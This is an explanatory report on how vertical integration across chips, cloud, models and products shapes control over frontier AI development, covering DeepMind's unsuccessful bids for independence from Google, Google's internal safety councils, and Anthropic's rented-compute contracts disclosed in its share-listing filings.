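# How vertical integration shapes control over frontier AI development and its oversight

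## The layers of the AI industry and the questions their ownership raises

A company is vertically integrated when it owns successive stages of production. In artificial intelligence, those stages are designing and manufacturing chips, running data centers, training models, and building products that use the models. Google designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centers, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, started with the models and rent most of the hardware they need. Training a large model requires a great many chips, so the pattern of ownership affects how many separate organizations have to agree before a training run goes ahead.

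Google is an integrated firm. It develops frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability available at the time, and owns most of the hardware they run on and the products that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic are specialized labs, companies whose main business is models and that rent most of their hardware. Several large companies fall between the two.

### From chips to products

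The chain begins with accelerators, chips built for AI workloads. The most common are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, which the company first developed for video games. Google's equivalent is the tensor processing unit, or TPU. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits and sends the plans to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, and other contractors cut, package and test the chips.

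Very few companies can do any one of these jobs at the leading edge. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an OECD background note, identifies three areas where a single company has a share above 80 percent: ASML of the Netherlands in advanced lithography tools, TSMC of Taiwan in the fabrication of advanced AI chips, and Nvidia in GPUs for AI. Technology companies that design accelerators for their own services, such as Google, contract out the manufacturing, so even a "full-stack" AI company depends on another company's factories.

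Cloud providers, which rent out computing power from their data centers, have been moving into chip design. 姚 and 张 (2026), in *云服务商纷纷下场自研*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reported that a large model can use less than 70 percent of a general-purpose chip's power, and that custom chips can do the same work with 1.5 to 3 times the energy efficiency. They gave supply as the other motive, since a cloud provider that buys from a handful of chip sellers cannot set the pace of its own expansion. Nvidia's position still looks durable. TechNews 科技新報's *科技巨擘紛紛自研晶片！微軟、Google、Meta 全入局，圍攻輝達 AI 霸權* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that the company will keep 70 to 75 percent of the AI chip market until 2030.

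Finished chips go into server racks in data centers that have the power, cooling and network links to run them. According to the OECD's description of the supply chain, cloud providers then sell developers access to computing power rather than the hardware itself. This computing power, or compute, is measured in operations or in chips. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud together hold more than 60 percent of the cloud market.

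A developer uses that compute to train a model. The trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Most developers of frontier models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access by the query, so a company building a product on the model sends in text and gets text back without holding the weights. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

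The last layer consists of the chatbots, search engines, office software and coding tools that people use. It provides the layers above with revenue and information about how people behave. *AI 軍備競賽重心轉移* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese overview of the industry, describes how Google uses people's interactions with its applications to train its models. It also describes how the maker of Cursor, a code editor, used data from millions of programming sessions to adapt an open Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, into its own model, which reduced its reliance on the developers whose models it had been buying.

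### Owning, renting, investing and contracting

The explainer *Competition Notions in the World of AI* distinguishes vertical integration, in which a company carries out production, sales and distribution itself, from vertical agreements, in which it relies on other firms. Much of the AI industry runs on agreements that come close to integration, and these agreements differ a good deal in the power they confer.

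The owner of an asset decides who uses it and on what terms, and can put itself first. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, Google's chips are used by its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, other parts of the company, and outside cloud customers. Google's management decides how to divide the chips among them.

An AI company that leases computing hardware chooses what to train on it, but the owner can find another customer when the lease ends, or decline to add capacity when the company wants to grow. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic lease almost all of their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon, which also train their own models.

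An equity stake gives an investor a claim on future profits and sometimes influence over the company's decisions. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records an investment whose terms are public. In September 2025, ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral AI, received about 11 percent of the company, and took a seat on a committee that advises on strategy. An investor with such a stake hears about plans early and can argue against them, but cannot order the company to stop a training run. The OECD's 2025 note also raises the concern that an investor's governance rights can let information pass between companies that are supposed to compete.

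A long contract reserves capacity years ahead. Oracle and OpenAI signed one in September 2025 for $300 billion over five years. The buyer secures its supply but takes on a debt-like obligation to pay for it, which gives the buyer a reason to keep the machines busy. An exclusive contract can also keep rivals from inputs such as compute, as the OECD points out. Many deals combine these forms. For example, the chip designer AMD's agreement to supply OpenAI with GPUs included an option for OpenAI to acquire 10 percent of AMD's stock.

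*On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) uses the term quasi-integration for a minority stake, a partnership with exclusive rights to a key input, or both. The paper tentatively suggests that these arrangements arise because large technology companies want advanced AI in their products but cannot be good at everything, while labs fear running short of chips. Quasi-integration meets both needs and leaves the lab a good deal of autonomy. Because of such arrangements, a list of who owns what will understate the influence of a company like Microsoft, which has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI.

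### The map in 2024 and in 2026

Aguirre, a researcher at the University of São Paulo, made the first broad map of these ties in May 2024. It covers 25 companies and all 300 possible pairs of them, about 80 mergers and acquisitions worth over $100 million, and some 40 antitrust cases. Aguirre sorted the companies into five markets (lithography, chip fabrication, chip design, cloud services and AI labs) and marked each as "frontier" or "non-frontier" in the markets where it was active. A frontier lab was one whose best model fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models of 2022 and 2023. The study excluded Chinese companies because reliable data were hard to get.

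Nine of the 25 companies appeared in more than one market. Only Alphabet, Google's parent, was at the frontier in three: chip design, cloud and models. Microsoft was at the frontier in cloud and models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI appeared only as labs, and Aguirre placed xAI below the frontier.

The map also gave rough figures for market concentration using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten companies with equal shares score 1,000. Aguirre estimated about 8,150 for high-end GPU design, 4,600 for lithography, 3,800 for chip fabrication and between 1,750 and 1,936 for cloud services.

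Cen and colleagues used a different method to extend the evidence to October 2026. Starting from 36 model developers, they ran automated searches for each month from November 2022 and used a language model to extract every relationship described in the resulting documents. They identified about 9,700 organizations in more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, Google had the most connections (1,345), followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ties among these companies lasted, with Microsoft and OpenAI appearing together in all 48 months and Anthropic and Google in 44.

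Cen and colleagues computed the same index on a scale from 0 to 1, but used shares of documented relationships where Aguirre had used shares of sales. Compute and hardware scored highest, at 0.054, the value that about 18 companies with equal shares would produce, though the field has 740. Models followed at 0.036. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising even as more organizations join, and two of their measures support this. A third, the number of equal companies that would produce the same index, has also risen, which on its own would suggest that concentration is falling. Because the method relies on English-language public documents, its results reflect publicity as well as dependence.

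Estimates of chip ownership give stronger evidence of concentration. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had around a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. About three quarters of Google's share came from its own TPUs, whereas the other large cloud companies rely mostly on Nvidia. Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent. But companies that own compute don't necessarily use it for frontier AI. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

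xAI has changed the most since Aguirre's map. It bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. In June 2026 SpaceX also bought the maker of Cursor for $60 billion in stock. A lab that was independent in 2024 now belongs to a company with a supercomputer, a social network and a coding tool. Meta used to publish the weights of its Llama models, but it has kept the weights of Muse Spark, released in April 2026, private. Nvidia has agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the platform on which developers share open models. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice is examining the deal.

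| Company | Chips | Data centers and cloud | Models | Products | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs TPUs | Owns; rents out through Google Cloud | Gemini; equity in Anthropic | Search, Workspace, Android | 林; OECD; Cen and colleagues |
| Microsoft | Designs some; mostly Nvidia | Owns; rents out through Azure | MAI and Phi; equity in OpenAI | Business software | 林; Epoch AI; Cen and colleagues |
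| Amazon | Designs Trainium and Inferentia; mostly Nvidia | Owns; rents out through AWS | Own models; equity in Anthropic | Retail, AI services on AWS | 林; Epoch AI; Cen and colleagues |
| Meta | Designs some; mostly Nvidia | Owns; also rents from others | Muse, Llama | Facebook, advertising | 林; Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
| SpaceX with xAI and X | Buys from Nvidia | Owns Colossus; rents part of it out | Grok | X, Cursor | 林; Cen and colleagues |
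| OpenAI | Developing one with Broadcom | Mostly rents | GPT | ChatGPT, Codex | 林; Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | Uses others' designs | Mostly rents, in part from SpaceX | Claude | Claude | 林; Epoch AI |
| Nvidia | Designs most AI accelerators | Gaming cloud; certifies partners' sites | Nemotron, with open weights | Hugging Face (purchase agreed) | 林; OECD; Bologa |
| Alibaba | Designs Hanguang 800 | Owns; rents out through Alibaba Cloud | Qwen | Online marketplaces | 姚 and 张; OECD |

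### Four kinds of control

"Control" over AI development covers several powers, and the same company does not always hold all of them.

Control over training is the power to start a run, keep it going or stop it. The developer's management has the most direct control. The owner of the chips has less precise control, because it can withhold them but cannot easily steer the training that runs on them.

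Release is a separate decision. A company can leave a finished model unused, give it to a few testers, put it in a product with a large audience, or publish its weights, which nobody can then recall. Meta made such a decision by itself when it switched from Llama to Muse Spark. When one company trains a model and another distributes it, the distributor also has a say in whether users see it.

Whoever allocates scarce accelerators in effect decides which developers can try to train a frontier model. A cloud provider with its own AI laboratory makes that decision about its competitors.

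The remaining power is control over what outsiders can see. When Nvidia sells GPUs to a cloud provider that rents them to a lab, three companies have records of the transactions. When Google installs TPUs in its own buildings for its own researchers, most of the records stay inside Google. Aguirre noted that information about TPUs is scarcer than information about Nvidia's GPUs. Compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply, are of little use unless someone outside the company can learn how much compute a training run used.

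A specialized lab that rents its hardware typically controls training and release, while its cloud provider controls access to compute and can see at least how much the lab uses. In an integrated firm, one chief executive has authority over all four of these powers. Any outside check, meaning a person or body outside the firm that can inspect, delay or stop training or release, must then come from somewhere other than a cloud provider.

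### Five claims about integration

People who study or regulate the industry make five claims about what integration does, and some of them pull against each other.

One concern is that vertical integration puts decisions in fewer hands. Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, raises a version of this concern in *Who Wins AI?* (2026), which describes four futures for the AI market that differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build them. All four carry a risk of excessive concentration, though at different layers, and chip and compute suppliers do well in all four. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) extends the concern to politics, warning that dominant integrated firms could exert undue influence on the rules that apply to them.

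Competition lawyers and economists are more concerned that integration limits who can reach the frontier. Bologa reports that Gail Slater, former head of the US Department of Justice's antitrust division, worries about a dominant cloud provider favoring its own AI through pricing, bundling or preferential access to compute. The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey argue more broadly that market power in AI, whatever its source, limits entry and variety. Economists usually have in mind foreclosure, in which a company refuses to supply rivals or supplies them on bad terms, losing some sales now but facing weaker competition later.

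The OECD supports parts of both positions. In a 2026 brief, it says that integration threatens the openness of AI markets, but also reports that the number of developers offering the best performance for a given price rose from two to eight in three years. In a 2025 note, it lists benefits of integration, including better coordination and the removal of double markups, where two companies in a supply chain each add their own margin. It adds that a large company moving into a neighboring layer may be the only realistic challenger to the company that dominates it. Google is an example, since its TPUs compete with Nvidia's GPUs.

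Aguirre gives arguments that integration could make firms either harder or easier to regulate. An integrated firm can keep secret how many chips it has and how large its training runs are. Similarly, research on taxation suggests that integrated companies are better able to avoid taxes when fewer of their transactions involve a third party who might report them. But an integrated firm may find it easier to meet strict rules on privacy and cybersecurity, and a regulator who wanted monitoring or shutdown mechanisms built into chips would have fewer companies to persuade. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman lean toward separation, and Aguirre cites their suggestion that the law could require a company to split the design of models from the ownership of the data centers that train them.

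Fewer people openly support the claim that integration makes firms more careful. Aguirre writes that integrated companies "arguably" invest more in safety, and cites work by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager suggesting that integration could encourage such investment, especially if the dominant firms make safety a priority. The result therefore depends heavily on what the people in charge of those firms want.

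Others hold that integration gives companies a race incentive, a reason to develop or release sooner than they otherwise would because a rival might get there first. 字母榜's *全栈AI，其实是个陷阱？* (2026), a Chinese business commentary, argues that a company active in chips, compute, models, agents, applications and devices comes to treat each as a fight it must win. It is mainly concerned with the strain on the company's money and attention, and it cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in August 2026 that OpenAI could not do everything and had to give up some decent products. 林 reports a common industry view that competition drives integration, because a lead in one layer no longer protects a company and it must spread into the others to survive. Aguirre likewise lists the belief that the winner will take everything among the forces driving integration. If this is right, finding integration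 and racing in the same company would not show which caused the other. Aguirre also found in 2024 that theoretical work on AI races dealt with rivals in the same layer, and that research on vertical relationships was lacking, as were empirical studies of either kind.

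## DeepMind's attempts to gain independence from Google

Google DeepMind, the lab that develops the Gemini models, began as an independent company in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do intellectual work at least as well as a person. Google bought the company in January 2014. Over the next seven years, the founders looked for a way to give someone other than Google's management a say over what they were building. Their efforts tested whether a lab inside an integrated firm can be subject to an outside check.

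### The terms of the sale

Accounts differ on how badly DeepMind needed a buyer. Hodson (2019) wrote in *DeepMind and Google*, an article for The Economist's magazine 1843, that the company had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. Sebastian Mallaby's history of the lab, *The Infinity Machine*, describes growing financial strain, according to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Peter Thiel, an early investor, had stopped putting money in by late 2012, and Hassabis disliked raising money. Facebook offered a higher price than Google, and Elon Musk also tried to buy the company. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so the book probably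 draws heavily on Hassabis's view of events.

Hodson put the price at $600 million and reported that DeepMind would operate as a separate entity with access to Google's cash and computing power. The two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. Any AGI that DeepMind created would come under a panel called the Ethics Board. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the arrangement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous technology. Another source said all three founders sat on the board.

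Five years after the sale, the public still did not know who the board's other members were, and DeepMind declined to answer Hodson's detailed questions about the agreement. As Hodson described it, the agreement covered AGI, which nobody had yet built. It gave the board no obvious power over the research and products that would come before AGI, and someone would have to decide when a system counted as AGI. Because the board included DeepMind's founders, it could protect the company from Google but would be a weaker check on DeepMind itself.

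### A board that met once

An oversight board met once, in August 2015. Mallaby describes the meeting in an excerpt from his book that the magazine Colossus published in March 2026. It took place at SpaceX, and those invited included Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Four months later, Musk and several others announced OpenAI, a rival lab, and Hoffman was one of its backers. In a passage that *Book review* quotes, Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard against him.

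Google's ownership had little to do with this failure. In 2015 few people outside the labs took AGI seriously enough to oversee a company trying to build it, and some of those who did wanted to build it themselves. The founding of OpenAI also ended Hassabis's hope of bringing the best researchers together in a single careful project.

Hodson's 2019 account of a board with legal power over AGI is hard to reconcile with a single meeting in 2015. The contract may have stayed in force after the board stopped meeting, or there may have been two separate bodies. Either way, the founders kept looking for a stronger arrangement, which suggests they did not think the existing one was enough.

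### Nine seats, then $5 billion, then $15 billion

According to Mallaby's Colossus, the next proposal was a nine-member board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet, and three independents. If the board decided by simple majority, either company would have needed the support of at least two independents to outvote the other. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected that AI was central to Google's products.

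That objection follows from integration. An owner that holds a research lab as a financial investment can let a board restrict what the lab does. Google wanted DeepMind's research for its own services, so a board that could hold back DeepMind's work could also have held back Google's products. *Book review* describes significant tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017. It finds Pichai a bit short-sighted about AI in Mallaby's telling, but he was right about how much Google would come to depend on the lab.

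DeepMind's leaders then planned to leave Google with $5 billion from outside investors. Hoffman offered $1 billion of it, despite the quarrel over OpenAI. They still needed Google's consent to take the company with them, because Google owned all of it. The founders could have resigned and started again, but they would have lost DeepMind's code, unpublished results and access to Google's data centers.

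The sums were large for a research lab at the time. According to Hodson, in 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff, billed other Alphabet companies £54 million and lost £282 million. Its loss in 2019 was £477 million, or about $660 million. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted about seven and a half years.

In 2018 the talks produced a term sheet, a summary of the main points that two parties agree on before writing a full contract. It provided for $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year, more than twice what DeepMind lost in 2019. The deal collapsed before it took effect.

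Both sides had some leverage in these years. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google, and that Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. But Google controlled the money, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had postponed by two years the date on which the founders could leave with their full payment from the sale.

### Google absorbs DeepMind Health

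While the question of DeepMind's independence was still open, Google took over one of its divisions, DeepMind Health, which Suleyman had run since February 2016. The division was building Streams, a program to warn doctors when a hospital patient was getting worse. The work required patients' records, so Suleyman appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. He also wrote that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services.

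Google's health division became public on November 8, 2018, and news that DeepMind Health would join it followed five days later. Hodson learned from freedom of information requests that DeepMind had given its partner hospitals only three days' notice. DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the partner's consent, and that making Streams a Google service did not let other Google products use the data.

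The review panel had no power to stop the transfer, but DeepMind had made the panel weak before Google stepped in. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 over concerns that it was window-dressing. People familiar with the event told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the governance powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it did not recall this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, defended it, saying its members owed DeepMind no confidentiality and could speak openly.

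### The end of the talks in 2021

In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that its negotiations with Google for more independence had ended, as Parmy Olson first reported in the Wall Street Journal that May. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of Olson's report, notes that DeepMind's proposals had included a partial spinout. According to The Verge's summary, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, the founders had suggested the legal structure of a nonprofit because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google answered that this made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind.

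Olson also reported that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives, the Advanced Technology Review Council, would now oversee DeepMind's work. The council was reportedly Google's highest review board. DeepMind's leaders had once proposed a board on which Alphabet would hold only a third of the seats. DeepMind's spokesperson said that the company had explored various structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support.

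### The merger with Google Brain and the change of principles

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. The company had declared a "code red" a few months earlier, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hassabis told Mallaby that this was "wartime."

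The merger made Hassabis head of the combined lab, Google DeepMind. It ended most of the separation the founders had negotiated in 2014, but gave Hassabis authority over Google's main AI effort. A person who wants powerful AI developed carefully might reasonably prefer running Gemini to running a smaller lab with its own charter. However, Hassabis held that authority as a Google executive, and the lab's work was now much harder to separate from Google's products.

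Google's public commitments proved easy to change. In 2018, after a backlash over a defense contract called Project Maven, the company published AI Principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025, according to the Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). The change angered many DeepMind engineers. Google had written the principles itself and needed no outside approval to change them.

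### The Pentagon contract

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. They were concerned about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words."

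Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, first tried to change the policy from within and sought the support of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. After months without success, Turner resigned in June. Other employees also said publicly that they had quit over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

A group of staff in London began campaigning for a union in May. Nolan described it as the first formal attempt to unionize a frontier lab. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service. A spokesperson said that the process was at an early stage and that Google would negotiate in good faith. The union's supporters were trying to regain influence that the founders had once sought through contracts and boards. Recognition would give them a right to bargain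 but would not by itself let them veto what Google sells.

Several of Google's competitors made similar choices under quite different ownership. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all signed classified-use agreements. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. An independent DeepMind would have been free to refuse too, but OpenAI's choice suggests that DeepMind might well have signed.

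### The reorganization of August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would give up daily management of the lab. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai, and no one took the title of chief executive. His responsibilities include Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. Hassabis, who had negotiated twelve years earlier to keep DeepMind separate, wrote that the lab had become "the AI engine room of Google."

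Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works, and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a small step in a gradual trend. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the change as a transfer of power from London to California. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Google DeepMind remained committed to London, where Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay, and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

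The Information, a technology news site, thought the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab from day to day. Google's earlier appointments give this view some support. When Google made Kavukcuoglu its chief AI architect in June 2025, he reported directly to Pichai in that role but continued to report to Hassabis as DeepMind's technology chief, according to Reuters. In August 2026 Google ended his reporting line to Hassabis, so Kavukcuoglu, who manages Gemini, now reports only to Pichai. Hassabis can still advise and probably has a good deal of influence, but if Kavukcuoglu and Pichai disagree about whether to train or release a model, Pichai decides.

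The reorganization came when Google wanted to go faster. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, but the delays are weak evidence of caution, since three engineers blamed them on the company's failure to prioritize coding. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reports that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had urged the lab to move faster at an April meeting with hundreds of employees. In an August note to staff, Pichai called for Google to "accelerate all this work." In his own note, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu kept the mission of building AI responsibly and asked for "absolute intention and velocity."

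### Who reviews the risks of Gemini

Google has several internal bodies that review the safety of its models. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on severe risks from its most capable models, named three: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The policy sets warning levels for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. When a model reaches a warning level, bodies such as these councils review and approve a plan for dealing with the risk. If the model has reached the dangerous level itself, a governance body must also find its protections adequate before Google makes it generally available.

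The councils depend on staff who test the models. In August 2026 Google was preparing to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organization, which handles public policy and government relations. The move was due in early September. The team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported concern inside the company that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models.

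One argument for the move is that evaluators outside the lab do not report to the manager whose launch they might delay. But global affairs has its own interest in the results, because it lobbies governments about how to regulate Google's AI. Evaluators also need early access to models and the trust of the people training them, and both may be harder for a team in another part of the company to get.

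All of these bodies are part of Google and get their authority from its management. A council can stop a release under company policy, but the company can revise the policy, as it did with the AI Principles. The lab and the global affairs organization both ultimately answer to Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. Brin and Larry Page, Google's other founder, have long held a majority of the votes at Alphabet through shares with extra voting rights. Brin is therefore among the people who could overrule Pichai in favor of caution, but he spent the spring urging the lab to speed up. Governments can impose duties on Google, but nobody outside the company sits on a board with a vote on whether Gemini's training goes ahead.

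### Would an independent DeepMind have kept its outside check?

There is a strong case that ownership defeated outside governance in the years after 2015. Google was DeepMind's only shareholder, so the nine-member board, the spinout and the nonprofit structure all needed Google's agreement. The founders could threaten to leave, but Google could postpone their payments and wait. The lab also became more valuable to Google's products each year, which gave Google more reason to refuse.

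Google could support Jeff Dean's departure more easily than DeepMind's independence because he and his cofounders were leaving a valuable asset, Gemini, with the company. On the day of the August reorganization, Dean and three other senior Google researchers announced Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Dean told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions outside its pure financial interest, something a public company like Google has less freedom to do. Google agreed to be a founding investor and to supply cloud computing, so Discovery Loop will still depend on it for some of its money and compute.

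OpenAI's history is the main reason to doubt that independence would have been enough. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit, a structure close to the one DeepMind's founders later requested, and in 2019 created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023. Altman returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint its directors but held only about a quarter of the shares.

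An independent DeepMind would have faced similar pressure. The $5 billion that its leaders hoped to raise was a lot for the lab in 2018, but Microsoft alone has since put far more into OpenAI. DeepMind would have had to return to investors or cloud providers several times, and each could have asked for weaker restrictions in exchange. *Book review* concludes from the examples of OpenAI and Anthropic that raising enough money as an independent company was possible but hard. The same post reports Mallaby's account that OpenAI, which like Anthropic was not part of an integrated firm, rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release something similar.

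DeepMind's conduct also gives some reason for doubt, because its founders wanted independence from Google more consistently than they wanted other people to have authority over them. Its first oversight board failed when outsiders invited to join it became competitors, and according to Hodson, Suleyman refused to give the health panel stronger powers.

Still, if an independent DeepMind had given up its safeguards, it would probably have had to do so in public. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal authority over its nonprofit's assets, and they obtained commitments on safety and governance before the change went ahead. DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google in private, and no public official had a say when Google ended the talks. Most of what outsiders know about those talks comes from anonymous sources and a book published years later.

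## Anthropic's frontier models on rented chips

DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google mainly because Google could promise enough compute, but Anthropic never joined a company that owned data centers. Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it trains and runs its Claude models on rented hardware, much of it from companies with competing models. By mid-2026 Claude was ahead of Google's Gemini, so a developer can reach the frontier without owning the chips and data centers its models run on. Anthropic's contracts determine what the owners of that hardware can do to it. Many of the terms became public in the autumn of 2026, when the company was preparing to sell shares.

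### Commitments of $900 billion

Anthropic published its Form S-1, the usual form for the registration statement a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before listing shares in the United States, on October 26, 2026. It had amended the filing twice by November 10. In the later amendment, it reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30.

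Anthropic's long-term contracts with the three largest cloud providers require minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the total at $276.2 billion. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can also drop any part of the Microsoft contract for which Microsoft has not delivered the capacity.

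Broadcom, a chip company that helps Google make TPUs, leases equipment to Anthropic on similarly firm terms. A draft of the S-1 that Reuters saw in September put these leases at about $161 billion. Neither company could cancel them except in a default, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | When Anthropic can leave | Sources |
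|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud services | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach by Google | Sean; Zinner |
| Google and others, additional TPU capacity | Estimated $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Amount depends on delivery and pricing | Zinner |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach by Amazon | Sean; Zinner |
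| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach, or where Microsoft has not delivered | Sean |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Zinner |

Anthropic may not have to pay the full $900.9 billion, and it may not receive all the capacity. In *Anthropic, Amended*, a reading of the November 2 filing, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found that about $213.8 billion of the commitments could end early or depended on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining financing, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a cloud company, lapses if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its facility.

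Anthropic bought much of its present computing capacity in a hurry. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how the company rushed to sign cloud contracts after unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork, its agents for programming and office work. In the third quarter of 2026, about half of Anthropic's compute bill, $5.0 billion, came from short-term commitments, which the company said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts.

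*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the extra cost helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion. The other main cause was $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. An integrated firm can meet a surge in demand by taking chips from its other businesses, though it gives up what those businesses would have earned with them.

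### The SpaceX leases

SpaceX rents Nvidia GPUs in its Colossus data centers to Anthropic and also develops a competing model, Grok. The companies made their first deal in May 2026, three months after Musk called Anthropic "evil." According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), the deal eased a severe compute shortage at Anthropic and gave SpaceX revenue from idle machines just before it sold shares to the public.

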